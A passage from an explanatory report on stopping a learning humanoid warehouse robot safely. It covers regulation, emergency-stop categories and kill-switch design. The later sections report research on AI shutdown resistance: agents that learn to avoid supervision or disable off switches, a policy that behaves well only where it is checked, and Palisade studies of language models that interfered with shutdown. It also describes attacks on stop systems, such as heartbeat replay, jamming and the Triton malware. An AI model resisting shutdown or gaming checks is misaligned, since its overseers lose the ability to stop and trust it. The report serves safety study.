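| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | Its rules on self-evolving behaviour apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists, such as biometric identification | None, unless the robot has such a use |
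| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that remain directly under the AI Act; deadline for the new machinery requirements | Requirements based on Article 15 apply by this date |

The amendments did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date of 20 January 2027. For about a year and a half after that date, the robot may therefore be subject to the Regulation's existing rules on learning but not to the ones modelled on Article 15. A robot that reaches the EU market before that date needs to meet only the older machinery directive, even if it then learns for years.

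The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is more specific about physical danger than Article 15. Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including those the machine makes while learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These rules favour fixed limits around a learning policy, because a manufacturer can show that a speed cap works much more easily than it can show that no future θ is dangerous.

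The Regulation also makes it easier to find out whether the robot has changed. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to that software. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. But the duty to identify software applies only to software installed on the machine, so it does not cover a planner that runs in the cloud.

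It is unclear which robots count as self-evolving because, as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out, the Regulation contains no explicit technical definition. In *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, Intertek suggests that even a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells help with compliance, so it benefits from a broad reading, but the Regulation's wording does allow one. The classification matters most for learned systems that perform a safety function, such as detecting people and slowing the robot, because an independent body must take part in the assessment if these systems count as self-evolving. The requirement probably wouldn't apply to a planner that only chooses shelves, but a movement policy that keeps a 60 kg robot upright is harder to classify.

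Most weekly updates do not require a new assessment. The Regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs certain new protective measures as a result. A planned update therefore does not count, even if it makes the robot fall more often. The manufacturer's other duties remain, but much then depends on how well its original risk assessment anticipated what the robot would learn. The AI Act relies partly on monitoring after sale to address this kind of gap. One of its recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties, among others, to machinery by August 2028.

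The law is less helpful when a supplier changes its cloud model. The amended Article 25 of the AI Act, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That article no longer applies directly to machinery, and it is not among the provisions the Commission must carry over. The warehouse company's contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before any change to the planner and to keep the old version available for a period while the company tests the new one.

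### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed answer for medical devices that use AI. Along with the device, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, while other significant changes still need one. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. In the guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether changes will happen automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site.

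Both systems make planned changes easier, but the FDA reviews the tests before it allows the changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker of the warehouse robot could plan a year of updates to the shelf planner without showing any outside body how it will test them.

The FDA's approach would be more expensive for robots. A program that reads medical scans can be retested on thousands of stored scans overnight, whereas a new movement policy needs physical trials. The approach also suits periodic updates better than learning on the job, which leaves no finished version to test before a change takes effect. Still, the warehouse company could ask the robot's maker for a similar plan as a condition of purchase. The plan might allow weekly changes to how the robot grips boxes after 60 trials without a dangerous failure, and require the full 300 trials for any change to how it walks.

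## Emergency stops and power cut-offs on the robot

Speed caps and change plans cover the hazards that someone foresaw. The fourth premise of the argument for isolated testing covers the rest, because it assumes that people or safety devices can stop, in time, whatever the test missed. The most direct means are on the robot or within reach of it. An emergency stop brings the robot to a safe state when a person or sensor triggers it. A power cut-off removes energy from the motors or from the whole robot. (A kill switch, which works by a command sent from a distance, has weaknesses of its own, and the next section covers them.)

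Cutting the power is enough to make most factory machines safe, but it can cause an accident with a robot that has to balance.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | Power to the motors | A fixed robot arm | The warehouse robot while walking |
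|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes lock the joints and the arm stays put | The legs go limp and the robot falls |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | The arm slows down, then locks | The robot halts and, given enough time, sits or kneels before the power goes |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm holds its position under power | The robot halts and keeps balancing |

A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, is not allowed for shutdown in the event of danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor maker. A machine that still has power can move again if the fault continues. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, from a motor manual, restates the standard's rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. Both remove power, and a humanoid cannot safely lose power while standing, so it has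 to reach a posture in which it can.

Suppliers describe category 1 slightly differently. In wenglor's version, the power goes off after a time delay. In Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, it stays on until the machine has stopped. The difference hardly matters for an arm. For the warehouse robot, a one-second timer could cut the power just as the robot stops, while it is still standing. But a circuit that waits for the robot to report that it has sat down might never cut the power if the robot is malfunctioning. A designer can combine the two by cutting the power when the robot reports a safe posture or when a timer runs out, whichever comes first.

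### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a separate standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition, requires that:

- a single human action starts the stop;
- the stop works at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode;
- it stays in force until a person resets it, and the reset does not restart the machine;
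- it ends dangerous movement without creating additional hazards;
- the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the effects of pressing it.

The last two are difficult for a humanoid. If pressing the button makes a 60 kg robot fall, the stop creates a hazard, and whoever presses it first has to check who is standing beside the robot.

The standard applies to stops that a person triggers. Engineers usually call a stop that a sensor triggers a protective stop. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from a manual for an industrial robot controller, allows category 0 or 1 for both kinds of stop.

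ISO also calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards such as fences. A common use of the fourth premise conflicts with this rule. A company that accepts a mediocre test because someone will be standing by with a stop button is substituting the stop for other protection.

### Separating the stop from the policy and the network

People need the stop most when the robot's software is doing something wrong, so the stop should not depend on that software. If the policy received the button press as just another observation, the robot's response would be as uncertain as any other learned behavior. If the stop were a program on the same computer as the policy, one crash could disable both.

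Suppose the robot needs an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours, and the stop fails once in 1,000 presses. If the two failures are independent, the robot does something dangerous that nobody can stop about once in a million hours. If the fault that caused the dangerous behaviour also disables the stop one time in ten, this happens about once in 10,000 hours, roughly a hundred times as often.

A stop that relies on the building's Wi-Fi or a cloud service has the same problem when the connection drops. It is also open to attack. Laflamme's intruder could disable collision detection on the Unitree G1, and could also disable a stop that existed only as software on that computer.

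The usual remedy is a separate circuit that must stay closed for the motors to have power. Pressing the button opens the circuit, and so does a broken wire. The manual rates the controller's safety inputs at category 3 of another standard, ISO 13849-1, which means that a single fault should not disable the safety function. These categories are unrelated to the stop categories.

A legged robot's emergency stop cannot be both gentle and completely separate from the software that controls the robot. In a category 1 stop, the robot must stay balanced while it halts and sits down, and the warehouse robot relies on its learned movement policy for this. The policy can still sit the robot down if the planner has sent it down the wrong aisle, but if the policy itself has failed, the only option left is to cut the power, and the robot falls. A simple hand-written routine for sitting down, running on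 a separate computer with its own sensors, would help in some of these cases, but it would have to take over a robot that may already be off balance.

### When a wireless stop loses its signal

A walking robot can't trail a cable, so its supervisor may carry the stop button on a hand-held transmitter. Designers use a heartbeat to give the same protection as a circuit that opens when a wire breaks. The transmitter sends a short message many times a second, and the receiver stops the robot if no valid message arrives within a set time. The robot therefore also stops if the transmitter's battery runs out, interference blocks the signal or the supervisor walks out of range.

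IEC 62745, the standard for wireless operator controls, distinguishes an emergency stop from an automatic stop in its current edition (IEC, 2017). It also covers lost transmission and loss of power.

A robot walking at 1.5 m/s travels another 0.75 m before a half-second time limit expires. A shorter limit reduces that distance but produces more false alarms. A false alarm interrupts a fixed arm's work for a few minutes, but it makes a humanoid fall if the lost signal triggers a category 0 stop. A lost signal should therefore trigger a category 1 stop, with the power cut as a backup in case the robot fails to sit down.

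An attacker can stop every robot in range by jamming the radio that carries the heartbeat. An attacker who records the heartbeat and replays it could keep a robot walking after the real transmitter has gone silent, unless the receiver can recognise old messages. The European text of the current edition, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), has no section on cybersecurity. The draft second edition, from the IEC (2025), adds one and sets levels of protection against both attacks. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and publication is planned for June 2027.

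### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may make the situation worse, because the robot can no longer catch itself or descend under control. His company has a commercial interest in alternatives to simple stops, but he is right about the physics.

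At 1.5 m/s, the 60 kg warehouse robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 60 × 1.5² ≈ 68 joules. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules. A fall caused by cutting the power therefore releases about seven times as much energy as the robot's walking motion contained. When the robot sits down under power, its motors absorb most of the energy released by the drop.

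Brakes that lock the joints, as on a fixed arm, would not reliably keep a walking robot from falling, because it is often partway through a step with its weight outside its feet. ISO 13850 notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece by magnetism, may need to keep running during a stop. Similarly, the warehouse robot may need to keep its grip on a heavy box.

At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry lacked even the basic "big red button" that stops a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025). She presumably meant a stop that leaves the robot in a safe state, since a button that only cuts the power is easy to fit. She also said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids, meaning ones able to share a space with people without handling the same objects.

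Wise says humanoids can't simply copy the wheeled robots that already move goods around warehouses. Those robots stay safe by avoiding contact and stopping when someone comes too close. A humanoid has to balance, and its main value lies in touching things. Her employer sold humanoids, so she had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (2025), Aaron Prather, a director at the standards organisation ASTM International, also calls stability the main safety concern for humanoids. He finds that no current standard fully covers the risks of dynamic balance. He proposes agreed measurements of how stable a robot is, and safety standards for how it should behave when it becomes unstable or someone does something unexpected. He also cites a study group of the engineering association IEEE that called for new tests of stability and falling. By Prather's account,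 a company that bought a robot with the controlled stop Wise finds missing would still have no standard test to prove that it worked.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, out for comment among the experts preparing it, and no later stage appears to be public. If the experts reach consensus, the next version needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and so does the final draft, according to ISO (2026).

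ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. She said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots and aimed to publish it around May 2028. Novanta, a company in the working group, explains in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

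ISO's draft *Robotics* covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it would cover the warehouse robot in an ordinary warehouse but not in a shop. It does not cover the hazards of working in freezers, which matters for a company that stores frozen food. Service robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics* entry for the new edition of that standard lists it as a final draft awaiting approval.

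ISO 25785-1 could set emergency-stop requirements specifically for robots that fall without power, because ISO standards for a particular type of machine take precedence over general ones, such as ISO 13850, where the two differ. Europe began adopting the draft in January 2026, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. But if the working group keeps to its schedule, the standard will appear about 16 months after the EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027. In the meantime, manufacturers will have to justify their own stop designs.

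### How far the warehouse robot travels

Suppose the robot is walking at v = 1.5 m/s. The stop circuit takes t = 0.3 s to act, and the robot then brakes at a = 2 m/s². The distance it covers is

d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 0.45 + 0.56 ≈ 1.0 m

If a person takes 1.5 s to see the danger and press the button, the robot walks another 2.25 m before the circuit receives any signal. That is more than two-thirds of the total distance of about 3.3 m.

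Cutting the robot's power removes the braking distance but adds a fall zone. A rigid body that topples from its feet reaches about as far as it is tall, so this robot's fall zone is roughly 1.7 m. The zone would be larger if the robot had its arms raised, held a box or slid along the floor. If the robot brakes to a halt but the timer cuts the power before it can sit, the total distance is the braking distance plus the fall zone.

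| What happens | Distance if a sensor triggers the stop at once | Distance if a person takes 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes and sits down | 1.01 m | 3.26 m |
| The power goes off while it walks, and it falls forward | 2.15 m | 4.40 m |
| It brakes, then loses power on its feet and falls forward | 2.71 m | 4.96 m |

Rodney Brooks, who founded the robot maker iRobot, keeps a similar distance. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* summarises his account of being "way too close" to one of Agility's Digit robots when it fell. Ten feet is about 3 m, which is longer than any distance in the sensor column but shorter than any in the other column.

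Halving the robot's speed cuts the 3.26 m in the table to about 1.5 m, but the fall zone stays at 1.7 m because it depends on the robot's height. The robot can also fall sideways, so a humanoid that loses power could hit a person standing a metre to one side, who would be safe from a wheeled cart that stops in a straight line.

A sensor would shorten the stopping distance more than better brakes would, because it removes the human reaction time. But its detection range must also allow for the person's movement. The controlled halt takes 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 s, and someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers about 1.6 m in that time. The sensor would have to detect people at least 2.6 m away, even if it responds instantly and the robot stays upright.

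### Triton

An emergency stop that is separate from the learned policy is still exposed to attack if it has its own network connection. In 2017 attackers used malware that researchers named Triton to target a refinery's safety controllers, the computers that shut a process down safely when conditions become dangerous. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre, calls it the first attack to target such devices.

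According to the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017), the attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to reprogram the controllers from it. Some of the controllers detected a problem and went into a safe state, which shut down the plant and led its owner to investigate. SecurityWeek reports that a US indictment describes two such emergency shutdowns. The US Department of Justice charged an employee of an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry over the attack. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector.

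*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the HatMan malware could remotely control and compromise a safety controller, an ability it called nearly unprecedented. A compromised controller accepted the attackers' commands whatever the position of its physical key switch, which shows that a switch gives no independent protection if software can ignore it.

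The refinery's fail-safe design worked in that the controllers shut the plant down when the attack went wrong. A legged robot is less protected by such a design, because shutting down can itself hurt someone. An attacker who can only shut down a refinery costs its owner money, but one who can trigger a category 0 stop on 40 walking robots can make them all fall at once. Few attackers have the resources of a state institute, and a warehouse is a less attractive target than a refinery, but the attacks on Unitree's robots needed only a few researchers.

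Bivans argues that safety should become "a networked utility", with robots checking in with a site-wide controller that slows them down when an area gets crowded. This could reduce the number of emergency stops, which is valuable for a robot that may fall during one. The addition is reasonable if the site controller can only add restrictions to a robot's movement, and if the robot's own stop works with the network off. The warehouse company should also keep the stop circuit free of any permanent programming connection. If the circuit uses a programmable safety controller, a technician can plug in a cable to reprogram it and unplug the cable afterwards.

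### Testing a stop in an isolated hall

An isolated hall is a good place to test an emergency stop because a button that works behind an air gap does not need the cloud. Testers can use wall cameras to measure how long the robot takes to start slowing after the press and how far it travels before it comes to rest. They should press the button at many points in the robot's stride, with and without a load, on wet and dry floors. They should then plan around the longest distance they record, since the robot travels farther than average when the press comes mid-step.

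Reliability is easier to test for the circuit than for the whole robot. With the robot hanging in a harness, a machine could press the button every ten seconds and complete 3,000 presses in a little over eight hours. If none failed, the 3/n rule would put the circuit's failure rate below about 0.1%, for a new circuit under those conditions. Testing how reliably the robot sits down from a walk takes much longer, because each trial needs a walking robot and some will end in a fall. If 300 trials passed without a failure, the same rule would put the failure rate below about 1%. An update to the movement policy can change how the robot brakes, so the company should repeat some of these trials after each update.

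The hall also suits tests of signal loss. Testers can switch off the transmitter, let its battery run down, carry it out of range, jam its signal or play back an old recording of it. These tests are less useful for predicting false alarms, because a shielded hall with one robot has little radio interference, while a warehouse has metal shelves, hundreds of other devices and perhaps 40 robots. The company should measure lost messages in the warehouse itself, with the robot's motors off.

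No test of the equipment can show whether someone will notice the danger and press the button. In a diagram in the first edition of the emergency-stop standard (ISO, 1996), the sequence starts when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, but a test in the hall usually starts when the tester presses the button. The tester is watching one robot, expects something to go wrong and has a thumb on the button, so even a measured reaction time of 1.5 s would be optimistic for a warehouse worker reading a label with their back to the aisle. If that worker takes ten seconds to notice, the robot will already have walked 15 m.

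The company can learn something about this by staging faults without warning during a supervised trial, behind a fence, after staff have had a few quiet weeks to get used to the robot. It should also record how often people see a fault but hesitate. Someone who has seen a robot fall into a shelf after an earlier press of the stop button may wait a second to be sure, while the robot travels another 1.5 m.

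## Remote kill switches and systems that resist being stopped

An emergency stop needs a person or sensor near the robot to trigger it. If 40 robots work through the night with two people on shift, the first person to notice a problem may be an engineer watching telemetry in the manufacturer's office. That engineer needs a remote kill switch, a command that can disable a robot, a fleet or the software that runs them from a distance.

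A remote stop command may never reach the robot. It may also reach a system that has learned to avoid interruptions, or one that finishes its task before stopping. A better-engineered link can reduce lost commands. Resistance depends on how the system learns and how its model responds to a stop request, and most research on it uses software agents.

### What a kill switch can reach

| Target | What stops | What carries on |
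|---|---|---|
| One robot | That robot | The other 39, which may have the same fault |
| The fleet | Every robot that receives the command | Robots that have lost their connection |
| The cloud planner | New plans for every robot that uses it | Walking and balance, which run on board, and the last plan each robot received |

Switching off the planner affects the whole fleet, but slowly. A robot already heading for a closed aisle would keep going until it reached the end of its plan, unless a rule on the robot makes it halt when the planner stops transmitting.

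Software companies have a similar difficulty. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine doesn't stop them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, for anything from one request to a whole company account. In the warehouse, operators could similarly cancel the planner's permission to send commands to robots, which would work even if nobody could find every computer running the planner.

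A kill switch can't undo what has already happened. If a faulty update has reached the robots, shutting down the update server leaves the faulty parameters on board. Stopping the planner doesn't cancel commands it has already sent to doors or conveyors.

A remote kill switch also helps only after someone notices the problem. Axios reports that OpenAI's new procedure requires staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.7 km in that time. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were detected every time. These systems monitor software agents, and a robot's fall is easier to detect than a hidden line of code. But a remote engineer who sees only telemetry may learn of a near miss late or never.

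### When the link fails or an attacker controls it

The simplest kill switch lets the robot work until a stop command arrives. If the link is up 99.5% of the time and outages are independent of dangerous faults, the command fails to arrive one time in 200. But outages and dangerous faults are often related. A failed router can both cut the robot off from its planner and block the command, and an intruder with full control of the robot's computer can make it ignore the network.

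The alternative is a robot that halts unless it keeps receiving a signal that permits it to run, like the hand-held transmitter's heartbeat in the previous section but sent over a longer distance. Anyone who can block the signal can then halt the fleet, and ordinary outages also stop robots. If each of 40 robots loses its link for more than ten seconds twice a day, a ten-second limit causes 80 needless stops a day.

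A designer can soften this by making each permission last for a fixed time T. Suppose the robot constantly renews a signed permission that lasts ten minutes. Short outages no longer matter, and an attacker has to jam the signal for ten minutes before the fleet stops, which gives staff some time to find the source. But if someone blocks the link to keep a stop command out, the robot can also walk for ten more minutes, or 900 m. With T at ten seconds it walks 15 m, and ten seconds of jamming stops everything. The same T sets both delays, so lengthening one lengthens the other. (In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related idea for AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence.)

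The company can choose a fairly long T if people near the robots have emergency stops that work without the network. It can also make the response gradual, so that a robot slows down after ten seconds without a signal and parks after ten minutes. The robot has to park by making a controlled stop rather than by cutting its power.

An attacker could misuse the kill switch itself. Mayoral-Vilches's security agent found credentials for the maker's cloud on a Unitree G1. If credentials like those were enough to send a fleet-wide stop, an attacker who compromised one robot could halt all the others. Robots should therefore accept only stop commands signed with a key that no robot holds. Requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide stop would guard against a rogue employee but would add delay.

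An isolated test covers little of what a remote kill switch depends on after deployment. Behind an air gap, a kill switch that runs through the maker's cloud can't reach the robot. The company can put a copy of the kill-switch server in the test hall, which tests how the robot responds but leaves out the maker's cloud, the warehouse firewall and the crowded Wi-Fi. A robot that needs a permission signal from outside won't start in the hall unless testers imitate the signal or turn the function off. If they turn it off, they are testing a different configuration from the one that will be deployed.

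### Robots that learn from being stopped

Even a stop that always works can cause trouble if the robot learns from it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and someone then shuts it down and carries it in to protect it, so it gets no reward. The learning algorithm treats these interruptions as part of the task, so the average reward for carrying drops to 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider carrying more important.

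An agent is safely interruptible if being interrupted does not teach it to avoid or seek interruption. Under Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition, an agent that people keep interrupting must still learn, in the long run, to act as well as if nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Consider a robot that chooses between two routes. Route A leads to a place where finishing the job pays 10 and stopping pays 0, and people force a stop there half the time. Route B pays 7. The robot keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each step, it moves that value towards a target:

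Q-learning: target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, action actually taken)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards, set to 1 in this example. The trip along route A gives no immediate reward, so r is 0.

- Q-learning uses the best action available at the end of route A, whatever people then force the robot to do. It values A at max(10, 0) = 10 and chooses A over B.
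- Sarsa uses the action that really followed, which was a forced stop half the time. It values A at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and chooses B.

Both robots stop when someone presses the button. But the Sarsa robot has learned to go where people don't press it, and if route B has no supervisor, the robot has in effect learned to avoid supervision. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it learn from an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. Once the repaired version has stopped trying random actions, it also values route A at 10.

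Their proof has a condition that fits badly with an emergency stop. If people stopped the robot at the end of route A every time, it would never discover what finishing pays. The robot must therefore ignore some presses while it learns, and fewer as time goes on. In one schedule that the proof allows, the robot obeys at step t with probability

θ_t = 1 − c′ / log t

where c′ is a constant no greater than 1. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the robot still ignores about 7% of presses at step one million. It draws again at each step, so holding the button down would soon work, but an emergency stop has to work at once and every time. The company should keep a stop that always works and accept that the robot may never learn what lies beyond the places where people always use it.

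The proof for Q-learning and Sarsa also assumes a finite number of states, each of which the robot can reach from any other. A robot that breaks a leg violates this assumption because it can't return to an undamaged state on its own. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safe. Policy gradients, which developers commonly use to train walking robots, are one family of such methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists them as not safely interruptible without changes.

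None of this affects a robot whose parameters and stored history stay fixed after release. It matters most for fleet learning. If a company labels every stopped attempt a failure, the next version of the policy will avoid whatever came before the stop. That could be a dangerous swing of the arm, but it could also be an aisle where a supervisor is watching closely.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a virtual world, where it keeps collecting simulated reward while people control the real machine. The agent then loses no reward when interrupted, so it has nothing to gain from avoiding the button. For a humanoid, this would need a simulation good enough to take over mid-task. It would also mean deliberately feeding false observations to a system whose records the company may later need.

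### Several robots and other algorithms

Safe interruptibility for one robot does not guarantee it for a group. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which keeps both cars moving fast. Adam is then afraid to brake even when he needs to, for example in snow, although his controls still work.

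Warehouse robots in a narrow aisle could learn the same habit if a supervisor hesitates to stop one robot when another is close behind it. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that a suitable learning rule solves the problem when each robot can see what all the others do. Robots that see only their own actions also need a signal that tells them when an interruption has happened, so that the software can remove those moments from what they learn. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias learning, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, their method of removal leaves the remaining experience as it would have been without interruptions. Sending every robot a log of all stops would be a simple way to supply the signal in a fleet.

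Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four algorithms in three small environments. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random, which represented damage to itself. In the third, the agent chose whether to do a job in reality or in simulation, and it could exploit a flaw in the reward in either. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the job if the policy exploited the flaw there.

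| Algorithm | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | Job with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Exploits the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor catches it |
| Virtual Sarsa, which works like the repaired Sarsa | No | Yes | The same |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated job, which nobody checks, and exploits the flaw |
| Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those that earn most | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

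Langlois and Everitt conclude that the difference depends on what an algorithm optimises, rather than on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as researchers had suspected. Their evidence is that Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following but still leaves the switch alone. Algorithms that ignore changes to their actions ignore both helpful and harmful changes. In a warehouse robot, an algorithm that ignores forced stops might also ignore a worn joint, unless the designer treats wear, but not stops, as part of the environment.

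The last row is directly relevant to isolated testing. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulated check and cheated in the real job. Nobody had programmed it to deceive, but this behaviour earned the most reward. The policy could distinguish the two settings because the environment labelled them, and the designers of a good test hall would try to avoid such labels.

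### The off-switch game

These algorithms learn from stops by trial and error. A more capable system might predict in advance that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it.

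Suppose the robot believes an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Propose it to a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The veto is worth 4 to the robot because it removes the bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

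People make mistakes, however. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, vetoing some good actions and allowing some bad ones, proposing is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of proposing falls below 2 when e exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better by bypassing the human. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and proposing is worth 10(p − e), so proposing is better only when e is smaller than 1 − p. This means the human must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which not deferring is reasonable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

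A constant error rate is a harsher assumption than the paper's own model, in which people mostly err when little is at stake. With β = 5 in that model, a person errs on 45% of decisions worth 1 and 12% of decisions worth 10. However, the game ignores the time lost by waiting. If the time lost to each question is worth 1, the limit on e in the first example drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

The result is an argument for designing robots to be unsure of their goals, within limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too certain has less reason to let a fallible human stop it, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty to leave the switch alone, and warns against machine-learning models that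 don't represent their own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' advice seems to conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's, since their robot treats a stop as evidence and Orseau and Armstrong's learns to disregard it. But the two papers make different assumptions about the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume it is already correct, so a robot stopped because of rain has nothing to learn about its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume nobody can write the reward down correctly, so the robot can learn something about it from being stopped. A warehouse has both kinds of stop, and the company can separate them by having staff record why they pressed the button.

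### Language models that avoided shutdown

The movement policy in the warehouse robot does not reason about its off switch, but a planner built on a language model could. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested this on a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog, saw through its camera and had the task of patrolling a room. Pressing a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN" would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw someone press the button, it took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

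Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate reliably, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but they show that the behaviour can occur on a real machine.

The dog's shutdown ran through software that the model could change. A hardware switch that physically opens the motor circuit would have prevented this way of resisting shutdown, because the model couldn't disable it by editing files. The switch would not stop the same model from directing other robots. A walking robot can also move away from a button on a wall, so a supervisor should carry the button.

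A remote kill switch can't be hardware alone, because it needs software to receive the command. The closest equivalent is a small separate computer on the robot that checks the command's signature and triggers the stop. Neither the planner nor the main computer should be able to change its software, and the planner's cloud account should have no access to the service that sends stop commands.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran a much larger study for Palisade, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which tested 13 language models in more than 100,000 trials, all in software. The models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. Models were also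 less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers set standing rules for a model, than when it was in the user's message.

### Ambiguous instructions as an explanation

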